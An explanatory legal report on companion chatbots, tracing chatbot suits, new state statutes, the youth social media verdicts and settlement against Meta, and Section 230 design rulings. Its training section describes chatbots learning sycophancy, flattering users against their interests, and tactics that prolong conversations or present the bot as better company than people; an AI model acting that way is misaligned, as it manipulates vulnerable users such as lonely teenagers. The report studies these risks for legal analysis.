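# Legal duties of care for companion chatbots after the youth social media lawsuits

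## What is a companion chatbot, and what is a duty of care?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company builds or a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. In 2024, parents began to sue chatbot companies in American courts over the deaths and injuries of teenagers who had talked at length with their products. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general became the first to sue the company Character.AI on behalf of a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). Legislatures have also been writing duties for chatbot companies. Much of the legal argument on all sides comes from earlier lawsuits over social media addiction.

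### Companions and assistants

Some chatbots are designed as companions. Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, many of them written by other users. Replika gives each user one artificial friend with a name, a face and some memory of earlier conversations. Companies offer general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for homework, search, writing and code, but people confide in them too. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) evaluated five companion apps. It included only products marketed for companionship, but acknowledged that some people use ChatGPT that way too. *Digital Companionship* (2025) places ChatGPT and Replika at different points on one spectrum and argues that the way people use them makes them less distinct than their marketing suggests.

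People's stated reasons for using a chatbot are also not enough to determine whether it is a companion chatbot. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of the chatbot users surveyed chose companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. Of those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. However, people willing to share their chats may not be typical, and some of those conversations were role-play.

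Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots this way also vary widely depending on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and 12% had gone to one for emotional support or advice. In March 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 whether they had ever discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. Its report, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 37% of those who used AI had done so, which is a little under a third of all the children surveyed. Only 5% of all the children would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported in October on a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and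 also used it either as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That last category includes a pupil who asks for reassurance before a test. The Common Sense figure is probably the most useful of the three for a lawyer, because it covers conversations in which a child might disclose a danger, whether or not the child treats the chatbot as a friend.

Many of these users are younger than the services allow. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

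A legislature that wants to regulate companions has to draw the line somewhere, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) distinguishes three ways of doing it:

- **Capability.** California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers a system with human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions.
- **Behaviour.** New York's law, in force since November 2025, looks at what the system does in conversation, for instance whether it retains information about the user or starts emotional exchanges unprompted.
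- **Intent.** The GUARD Act, a proposal in the US Congress, asks whether the company designed or marketed the system to simulate companionship.

The choice of definition determines whether a law covers general-purpose assistants. California exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants, but its definition does not depend on what the company intended. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), concludes that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed a later chatbot bill because it considered the definition too broad, and asked for New York's instead, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

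California has nonetheless kept its definition in a second statute, SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026. The statute's history shows why an intent test would miss much of what worries lawmakers. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the statute is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that the chatbot in his case was ChatGPT.

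### How a companion chatbot works

Companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it. The software, purpose and settings are worth considering separately because a legal duty may apply to only one of them.

A companion chatbot is built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next. To write a reply, the model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. After this first stage, the model can continue a story or a forum thread, but it does not yet respond to users in a consistent style.

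A chatbot's manner comes from post-training. The developer usually starts by training the chatbot on examples of good replies. Next, people (or another model) compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores replies. The gap between two scores predicts which reply the judges would prefer. The chatbot then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

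Training a model on raters' preferences teaches it courtesy and caution, along with anything else the raters liked. If they liked agreement, the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of companion-like behaviour in models, groups sycophancy with claims to human qualities, replies that present the chatbot as better company than people, and tactics that prolong a conversation after the user's question has been answered. Models not sold as companions can also show any of these behaviours.

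The remaining layers do not change the model's weights. A system prompt is text that the provider places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. It can set rules and give the chatbot a persona, such as a name, a history, a way of talking or a romantic interest in the user. Memory also works by adding text. The software saves notes or old messages and adds the relevant ones to the conversation, so the model writes as though it remembered, even though it does not ordinarily learn from one chat to the next. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. They can block a sexual reply to a child or show a crisis line when a message suggests self-harm. Age checks, break reminders and notifications are ordinary app features.

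One company may not control all of this. The company behind a small companion app may rent its model from a large developer, write the persona, store the memories and run the filters, but have little say over post-training. It is still the provider in this report's terms because it offers the chatbot to the public. Such a company could easily obey an order to display a crisis line, but would find it harder to obey an order to stop the chatbot flattering lonely teenagers. A system prompt might reduce the flattery, but the tendency is in the model's weights, which another company trained.

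### Negligence and its four elements

In American law, a duty of care is primarily part of negligence, the general claim for harm caused by carelessness. The person suing, called the plaintiff, must prove four things.

*Duty* means that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. Judges decide this point, mainly by asking whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the defendant's own conduct created the risk. A company usually has no duty to rescue a stranger, but that argument is weaker when the company's product talks to a child every night.

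A defendant *breaches* its duty when it does less than a reasonable company would have done in its place. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Juries do not do this calculation, but the two sides argue about these quantities. Showing a crisis-line message is a tiny burden, so even a small chance of a death outweighs it. Shutting every teenager out of a product that most of them use for homework is a far larger burden, and whether the risk outweighs it is an open question.

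To prove *causation*, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach (cause in fact) and that the breach was closely enough connected to the harm for the law to count it. Both are difficult to prove when a teenager was already unwell. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death, though they recognise exceptions.

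The plaintiff must have suffered *damage*, which is a harm the law compensates, such as death or physical injury. Courts are more reluctant to compensate distress alone, and a child who merely spent too many hours with a chatbot would struggle to recover anything.

### Three other routes

Plaintiffs and governments can also proceed without proving negligence. The table sets out the usual position; details differ between states.

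| Route | What the claimant has to prove | Who can sue | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and damage | The injured person, or the family after a death | Compensation, and punitive damages for extreme conduct |
| Strict product liability | A defect in a product, and injury from that defect | The injured person, or the family after a death | Largely the same as in negligence |
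| Consumer protection law | An unfair or deceptive business practice | The state attorney general; in many states consumers as well | Civil penalties, refunds and an injunction |
| Duty written into statute | Breach of the duty that the statute describes | Whomever the statute names | Whatever the statute provides |

Strict product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In principle, a company that took all reasonable care is still liable if its product was defective and hurt someone, although some tests for defective design also consider reasonableness. The claim also requires a product, and chatbot companies dispute that their software is one.

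The hardest part of a family's case is proving that the chatbot injured their child. An attorney general suing under consumer protection law can often win without proving injury to a particular child. It may be enough to show that the company advertised the service as safe for teenagers when it was not. Kentucky's suit relies on both consumer protection and data privacy law, according to Bloomberg Government. Penalties generally go to the state rather than the families, but an injunction can change the product for every user, which damages awarded to one family do only indirectly.

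When a statute sets out the duty, nobody has to persuade a judge that it exists. The weak point is enforcement, which a statute may leave entirely to officials. The law firm Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) found that state regulators enforced all the chatbot laws then in effect, and that California's SB 243 was the first to let injured people sue as well. They can obtain an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). Oregon and Washington have since allowed private suits too, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

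California's newer statute, Adam's Law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties begin on July 1. Public prosecutors, children and their parents can sue under it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. SB 243 expressly leaves a company's other legal duties in place, so a family can plead negligence, a defective product and a breach of the statute in a single complaint.

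### The stages of a US lawsuit

A civil case begins with a complaint, which contains only allegations. The defendant normally responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the claims fail even if every alleged fact is true. The judge therefore assumes those facts are true when deciding the motion. If the judge denies it, the law may allow such a claim. If the judge grants it, the claim fails in law as the plaintiff pleaded it, though the judge sometimes lets the plaintiff revise it and try again. Neither ruling decides whether the chatbot did what the complaint describes.

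Surviving claims go to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. Discovery often reveals a company's internal research and messages. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, and the judge decides from the evidence whether a reasonable jury could find for the other party. If the judge refuses the request, there is a real dispute to try, but the plaintiff has not yet proved the claim.

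At trial, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. The verdict is the first finding about what happened and who is responsible. The judge can still reduce an award or set the verdict aside. The verdict binds only the parties, and another jury can reach a different one on similar evidence. When thousands of similar cases are waiting, courts may try a few selected cases first, called bellwether trials, so that both sides can see how juries react.

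An appeal court decides whether the trial judge made a legal error, without hearing the witnesses again. Unlike a trial judge's ruling, however widely quoted, its published decision binds the courts below it. A single appellate decision on whether chatbot companies owe teenagers a duty of care could therefore matter more than several large verdicts.

The parties can settle at any point, and most civil cases that are not dismissed end that way. A settlement usually involves no admission of fault, its terms are often confidential, and it creates no precedent. In the best-known chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over her son's death. The suit largely survived a motion to dismiss in 2025, but Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled it and several others in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence.

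## What did the lawsuits over children and social media decide?

Juries ruled against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in two of the social media cases in March 2026, one in Los Angeles and one in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In August, during the second week of a third trial, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to most of the American states. No appeal court has ruled on either verdict, and thousands of other lawsuits are pending.

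### How the litigation is organised

The main defendants are Meta, Google (which owns YouTube), Snap (which owns Snapchat) and TikTok. The cases against them are in three places.

In a multidistrict litigation, a panel of federal judges sends similar cases from around the country to one judge, who handles the early motions and the exchange of evidence. The one on social media is before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, and has gathered thousands of cases since 2022, as Bansal reports in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (2026). The plaintiffs include young people, school districts and 29 state attorneys general.

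California's state courts have a similar arrangement under Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. It also covers thousands of lawsuits, and some of the plaintiffs live outside California. Plaintiffs in the test cases after the first one include people in Florida and Mississippi.

Some attorneys general have instead sued in their own state's courts, as New Mexico did in 2023. Each case proceeds under that state's law and at its own pace. None of these trial judges has to follow the others, so courts can reach different conclusions about whether the same feature of an app is negligent.

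### The Los Angeles verdict

Judge Kuhl's first test case went to trial in early 2026. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, whom the court papers call K.G.M. She started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine, and she said the apps had addicted her and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

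Her lawyers built the case on the services' features rather than on any particular video or post. They attacked endless feeds, autoplay, notifications that draw users back, like counts, and filters that alter faces. They did this because Section 230 often protects an online service from claims about what other people post.

On March 25, 2026, the jury found that both companies had been negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms and had failed to warn of a danger to minors that they knew or should have known about. The jurors also had to decide whether each company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in K.G.M.'s harm, which it could be without being the only cause. They could therefore accept part of Meta's argument that her difficulties came from elsewhere, including her family life, and still find the company liable. The vote was 10–2, and a civil verdict in California needs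 nine of twelve jurors.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then added punitive damages, which in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud.

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
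| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The $6 million award is small for both companies, but it matters because other cases are still waiting. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much as K.G.M., the total would be $12 billion. But one verdict doesn't reliably predict the next, because each child has a different history. When a lawyer for two later plaintiffs asked to combine their trials, Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

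The verdict is also narrower than many headlines suggested. The jury decided negligence claims, so it did not settle whether an app counts as a product under strict liability. Its finding about one woman does not show scientifically that social media harms teenagers in general. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) attacks the case on law and science. It argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers avoided Section 230, which Congress had not changed, by relabelling editorial decisions about other people's content as design defects. The legal objection matters more for an appeal.

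### The appeal and the later trials

Meta and YouTube asked the trial court to overturn the verdict. The judge refused on June 9, 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The appeal could produce the first binding decision in California on whether a plaintiff can bring this kind of negligence claim.

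Only one Los Angeles case has reached a verdict. Over the summer a Florida teenager withdrew his suit against Meta five days before trial, according to Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*. The court then scheduled a joint trial for two other plaintiffs: K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl. They sued in 2023 over features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's running count of the days two friends have exchanged messages. Jury selection began on October 28, according to CBS News's *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* (2026).

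TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Meta settled with K.D.B. on October 30, midway through jury selection, and disclosed no terms, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled with both plaintiffs on November 2, as Reuters reported in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

One of the school districts' test cases in Oakland also seems to have ended in a settlement. An unsigned online timeline, pq-cybarg's *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*, records that Meta settled with Breathitt County, Kentucky, on May 21, 2026. The court had selected that case from more than 1,200 suits by school districts.

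We can infer little from these endings about the merits of the cases. A company with an appeal pending has good reason to pay one or two plaintiffs rather than risk another loss, whatever it thinks of their claims. A teenager may drop a suit because it is weak, or because he does not want lawyers to question him about his mental health in open court.

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta began with an undercover investigation. Attorney General Raúl Torrez's office opened an account for a fictitious 13-year-old girl, which he said was soon flooded with sexual content and approaches from predators, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The state sued under its consumer protection law. In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had hidden the extent of the harm its apps did to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes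 Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in civil penalties, as Gioino reports in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026). That is $5,000 per violation, the maximum under New Mexico's statute. The total penalty depends as much on what a court counts as a violation as on this cap. A court might count each misleading statement, each child who used the app, or each time a child opened it.

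Before the states' trial in Oakland, the states proposed penalties of $1.4 trillion and Meta proposed $4 million. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the states' figure "unreasonable" and said Meta's was "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*. A chatbot company with millions of young users would face the same uncertainty about penalties.

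The second half of the New Mexico case concerned public nuisance, an old claim against someone who interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. The usual remedy is to make the defendant stop the nuisance or pay to clean it up. On August 6, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address the crisis. The Piñon Post reports that $420 million is for treatment and the rest is for prevention, screening and administration. Including the penalties, Meta owes New Mexico about $942 million. The company said it would appeal.

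Biedscheid also ordered changes to the apps, which last for five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). Meta has to keep improving its age assurance in the state, try within two years to build a model that is better at spotting children under 13, and make it easier to report them. Torrez told Gioino that the state had also secured a direct ban on romantic and sexualised conversations between Meta's AI chatbots and minors. That ban makes the order directly relevant to companion chatbots, although the case was about social media.

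The state also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. The Piñon Post reports that the judge declined to order them because doing so might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment.

### The settlement with the states

The states' trial in Oakland opened on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first with their consumer protection claims. The trial also covered allegations by all 29 states that Meta had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that restricts the collection of data from children under 13. An eight-person jury was to advise the judge, who would make the final decision.

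In 2024 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of the states' claims but let much of their consumer protection case continue. In her order, available on FindLaw, she wrote that the alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" about addiction and mental harm fitted readily within the states' laws. She later denied most of both sides' requests for summary judgment, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. The parties settled on August 26, so no court has resolved the disputed facts.

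According to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 52 attorneys general joined the settlement, representing 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

The multistate agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). About $12 billion of that is guaranteed, and Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years. The $18 billion figure in many reports apparently includes Texas (PBS, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

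The remaining $5 billion or so depends on Meta's competitors. According to Bansal and Hendrix, who quote the agreement, TikTok, YouTube and Snap would have to accept "substantively equivalent obligations" and make comparable payments. PBS mentions only YouTube and TikTok. If the condition is met, the restrictions on Meta's own apps also become stricter. The table combines Bansal and Hendrix's account with the terms published by the Minnesota Attorney General (2026).

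| Term | What Meta has accepted | If the rivals accept comparable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users aged 13 to 17 | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined | 60 minutes on each platform |
| Duration of the daily limit | Five years | Ten years |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | A longer block |
| Payments to the states | About $12 billion | About $5 billion more |

Meta justifies this clause by saying that teenagers move between dozens of apps, so limits on one company will not achieve much. That is plausible, and Meta also benefits commercially if its rivals lose the same hours of use. Julie Scelfo of the campaign group Mothers Against Media Addiction told Gioino that the company's appeal to its competitors was "all about market share". The clause also gives the states a large financial reason to pursue TikTok, YouTube and Snap.

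Several other terms apply whatever the rivals do. The apps must interrupt a teenager after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Only a parent can raise the two-hour limit, according to the privacy group EPIC. Meta must also mute notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer teenagers a non-personalised chronological feed. Within a year, it must have an age assurance system that can distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy.

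An independent auditor will check compliance for five years. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor together. The auditor can see internal documents and raw data, interview staff, and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

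Press releases from August 26 describe the deal as awaiting court approval. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, a court order whose terms the parties have agreed on, that same day. Meta then had six months, until late February 2027, to change its products. As of early December 2026, nobody can know how well the limits work.

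Critics have mostly focused on what the agreement does not change. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that it does not address infinite scroll, one of the main features that K.G.M. and the later plaintiffs attacked. The child advocacy group Fairplay was disappointed that Meta can leave its recommendation algorithms on by default, so teenagers will keep the personalised feed unless they choose the chronological one. Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* argues more broadly that Meta still earns its money by holding young people's attention. It calculates that the payments come to about ten days' profit a year.

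Meetali Jain, who directs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, argued that the agreement relies too heavily on parental controls when the company should have made the product safe in the first place. This is a fair criticism of some terms, but not of the night block or the daily limit, which apply unless a parent intervenes, so they protect a child whose parents never open the settings.

A more serious flaw in the audits is that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms. Outside researchers would then be unlikely to see the data on whether a two-hour limit or a 15-minute pause helps teenagers. That data would have been some of the best evidence available to legislators considering similar measures for chatbots.

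### What carries over to chatbots

Very little of this binds other courts, and the rulings by Kuhl, Gonzalez Rogers and Biedscheid are at most persuasive elsewhere. The settlement leaves the individual and school-district suits in place, even against Meta. A company can agree to terms that a court might have no power to impose on it after a trial, so Haley Hinkle of Fairplay went too far when she argued that Meta, by asking a court to approve the new protections, had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design. Biedscheid's refusal to order changes to Meta's algorithms suggests that courts can indeed impose less than a company can agree to.

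Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies can still copy how these cases were pleaded. They can challenge features that the company chose, which for a companion chatbot might include a romantic persona, memory of earlier conversations, or messages that call a user back to the app. They can also challenge the company's own statements about safety. Such claims succeeded for New Mexico and survived a motion to dismiss in Oakland. Challenging features is harder with a chatbot. A lawyer can separate Instagram's endless feed from the posts in it because other people wrote the posts, but when a chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it loves him, the words are part of what the company built.

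Internal documents may be even more useful. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they obtained through discovery. In EPIC's view, these show that the company understood the risks to minors. Such evidence helps prove that a company should have given a warning, and it can support punitive damages. A chatbot company probably has similar records, such as safety tests, measurements of how long people keep talking, and instructions to the raters whose preferences shape the reward model. It may also have the full text of the child's conversations with the chatbot, which could help either side.

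Some of the remedies would apply to chatbots with little change. A provider could impose a daily limit, a night block or a pause on a chatbot, much as Meta must on Instagram, and an auditor could check that it had done so. These measures work in the app around the model and would not change what the chatbot says when a teenager can use it. New Mexico's ban on romantic conversations with minors does cover what the chatbot says, and a company could try to comply by filtering the replies or retraining the model.

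## When does Section 230 protect the design of a platform?

Under Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The plaintiffs in the social media cases therefore attacked features rather than posts. Courts disagree about how far the provision also protects a service's design. The federal judge in Oakland has held that it blocks claims about most of the features that the states called unfair. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts held that it does not block such claims if the alleged harm comes from the features themselves rather than from the content of posts.

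### The text and the test

A company that relies on Section 230(c)(1) has to show three things:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term that covers almost any website or app.
2. The claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

Meta and its competitors easily meet the first requirement. Because of the third, a company remains responsible for its own words, such as an advertisement that calls its app safe, and for content that it helped to make unlawful. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), it refused to protect a flatmate-finding site's compulsory questions, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but protected an empty box in which users could write whatever they liked.

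Most of the argument about design concerns the second requirement, because "publisher" has two meanings. In everyday speech, a publisher decides what to print, how prominently and for how long, so running an endless feed looks like publishing. In defamation law, a publisher is someone who passes on a statement and is liable because of what it says. If Section 230 uses the word in this legal sense, it covers only claims that blame the company for the message in a post.

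Congress wrote Section 230 in response to two New York defamation cases. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reviewed their history in *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). In 1991 a federal judge ruled for CompuServe, which had little control over the publications it carried and no reason to know that one was defamatory. In 1995 a state judge held Prodigy liable as a publisher for a user's comments because it had removed some offensive posts from its bulletin board. A service that moderated its content was therefore in a worse legal position than one that did nothing, and Congress wanted to end that.

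### From Zeran to Anderson

Each federal appeal court binds only the trial courts in its own region. Three of these courts have shaped the argument about design.

In the first case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Kenneth Zeran sued AOL after someone used his name to post fake advertisements with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing on an AOL bulletin board. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that a service carrying millions of messages might severely restrict them if it were liable for each one. If it were liable only after a complaint, the court added, it would still have a reason to delete anything that anyone complained about, whether or not it was defamatory. The court therefore read Section 230 to bar lawsuits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to run, remove, delay or change a post.

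Later courts applied that phrase to software as well as to decisions about single posts. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died of an overdose after buying heroin from another user of a message board that a website's algorithm had recommended to him. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the website because its recommendations and notifications were neutral tools that helped users communicate.

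The same court found a limit in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat offered a filter that showed how fast the user was moving, and many users believed the company would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour. The plaintiffs' children died when their car left the road at over 100 miles per hour, with the filter open on one of their phones. The plaintiffs alleged that Snap had a duty to design a reasonably safe product. The court did not decide whether Snap owed that duty. It held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because Snap could have met the alleged duty by removing the filter, without altering anything users posted, and because the alleged danger existed even if users never shared what they recorded.

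The Third Circuit reasoned differently in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where a ten-year-old girl had died after trying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech rather than information provided by someone else, so Section 230 did not apply. As Mass Law Blog's *Commonwealth v. Meta* (2026) explains, the court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on the First Amendment.

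*Anderson* both helps and hurts plaintiffs. If a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company loses Section 230 protection but can argue that the First Amendment protects the recommendation. The decision is also hard to reconcile with *Dyroff*. Federal judges in Pennsylvania have to follow *Anderson* and those in California have to follow *Dyroff*, so courts can treat similar recommendation systems differently.

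### The feature-by-feature rulings in Oakland

Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set out her method for applying Section 230 in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (November 2023). She rejected as "all or nothing" both the companies' argument that Section 230 barred every claim and the young plaintiffs' argument that it barred none. For each feature, she asked whether the company could fix the alleged defect without changing how it published other people's content. If it could, she then considered whether the First Amendment barred the claim. The table shows the results for the claims of defective design.

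| Feature | Does Section 230 bar the claim? | Does the First Amendment bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| Endless feed and autoplay | Yes | Not considered |
| Notifications about other users' content | Yes | Not considered |
| Notifications about the company's own content | No | Yes |
| Weak age checks | No | No |
| Weak parental controls | No | No |
| Appearance-altering filters | No | No |

Judge Gonzalez Rogers concluded that fixing an endless feed would require the companies to publish less, because a feed that ends shows fewer posts. The plaintiffs objected that the companies had built "automated attention farming" that would hold a child's attention whatever the posts were about, and were not really choosing information for anyone. The judge replied that the companies' motive made no difference, because otherwise any website that earned money by keeping its readers interested would lose its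 Section 230 protection.

She applied the same reasoning to default time limits and night-time blocks, but allowed claims that the apps should have let users set their own limits. (A later list in the same order includes default limits among the surviving claims, which appears to be a mistake.) The states' settlement with Meta includes a two-hour limit and a night block, which the states might therefore not have been able to get from this judge after a trial.

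The claims about notifications failed for two reasons. Section 230 covers an alert that somebody has liked a photo, because the alert passes on another user's activity. It does not cover a Snapchat trophy for frequent use, which is Snap's own content. But the plaintiffs objected to when and how often the company sent such messages, and the judge saw no way to hold it liable for this without regulating its speech.

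Against the claim about *age checks*, the companies cited *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), in which another appeal court had rejected a claim that MySpace should have verified users' ages and kept children away from parts of the site. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because a company could use age information without restricting any posts, for example by telling parents that their child had opened an account. The claim about *parental controls* survived partly because the companies did not directly address it. Her reasoning on age checks also applies to that claim, since a parent who limits one child's access does not change what the company publishes to everyone else.

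The claim about filters was the closest to *Lemmon*. The plaintiffs alleged that a child could be harmed by altering and viewing a picture of her own face, even if she never posted it. The companies compared their filters to a magazine's digital alteration of famous film stills, which the First Amendment had protected in an earlier case. The judge answered that the earlier court had protected the finished images, not the editing software.

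Failure-to-warn claims survived for every feature, including the endless feed, because a company can publish a warning without changing its users' posts. Plaintiffs can therefore use these claims to bring most of the excluded features back into a case. This option may not last, since the judge later expressed "skepticism" about these theories and let them continue only "for now".

In October 2024, she applied similar limits to the states' claims in a second order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Section 230 protected most of the features but not Meta's alleged deception, so by the time of the states' trial, much of the case concerned what Meta had told or failed to tell the public.

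The state judge in Los Angeles was less receptive to the companies. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suits Go On in California State Court* (2023) reports that in October 2023 Judge Kuhl refused to let them use Section 230 or the First Amendment to block the allegation that they had designed their platforms to addict young people. That ruling helps explain why K.G.M.'s lawyers could build their case around endless feeds and autoplay.

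### Commonwealth v. Meta

Massachusetts sued Meta in state court in October 2023. It alleged that four kinds of Instagram features exploit teenagers' psychology to keep them using the app: frequent notifications, endless scrolling with autoplay, disappearing posts, and unpredictable rewards. As an example of unpredictable rewards, the state alleged that Meta deliberately delays showing new posts after a user swipes to refresh the feed, much as a slot machine builds anticipation. It also accused Meta of misleading the public about Instagram's safety and the company's efforts to exclude children under 13.

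On April 10, 2026, the Supreme Judicial Court ruled unanimously that Section 230 barred none of these claims. Meta had argued for the everyday meaning of "publisher", under which any claim about how, when or to whom a company shows posts would be a claim against a publisher. The judges saw some "commonsense appeal" in this reading, but they preferred the meaning from defamation law, partly because the CompuServe and Prodigy cases had prompted the statute. On their reading, a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it has two elements:

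- **Dissemination.** The claim blames the company for passing information on to other people.
- **Content.** The claim blames the company because of what that information says.

The claim about Instagram's features lacked the second element. Massachusetts alleged that the features prolonged teenagers' use of the app regardless of what the posts were about, so the claim was "indifferent as to the content published". The deception claims survived more easily because they concerned Meta's own statements. The claim about poor age checks also survived, because the state alleged that younger children were especially vulnerable to the same features.

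Meta had cited many decisions in its favour. The court found that, in all but one of the cases where Section 230 had applied, the harm came from particular content, such as the messages about heroin in *Dyroff*. The exception was the federal litigation in Oakland, and the court was "not persuaded" by Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning.

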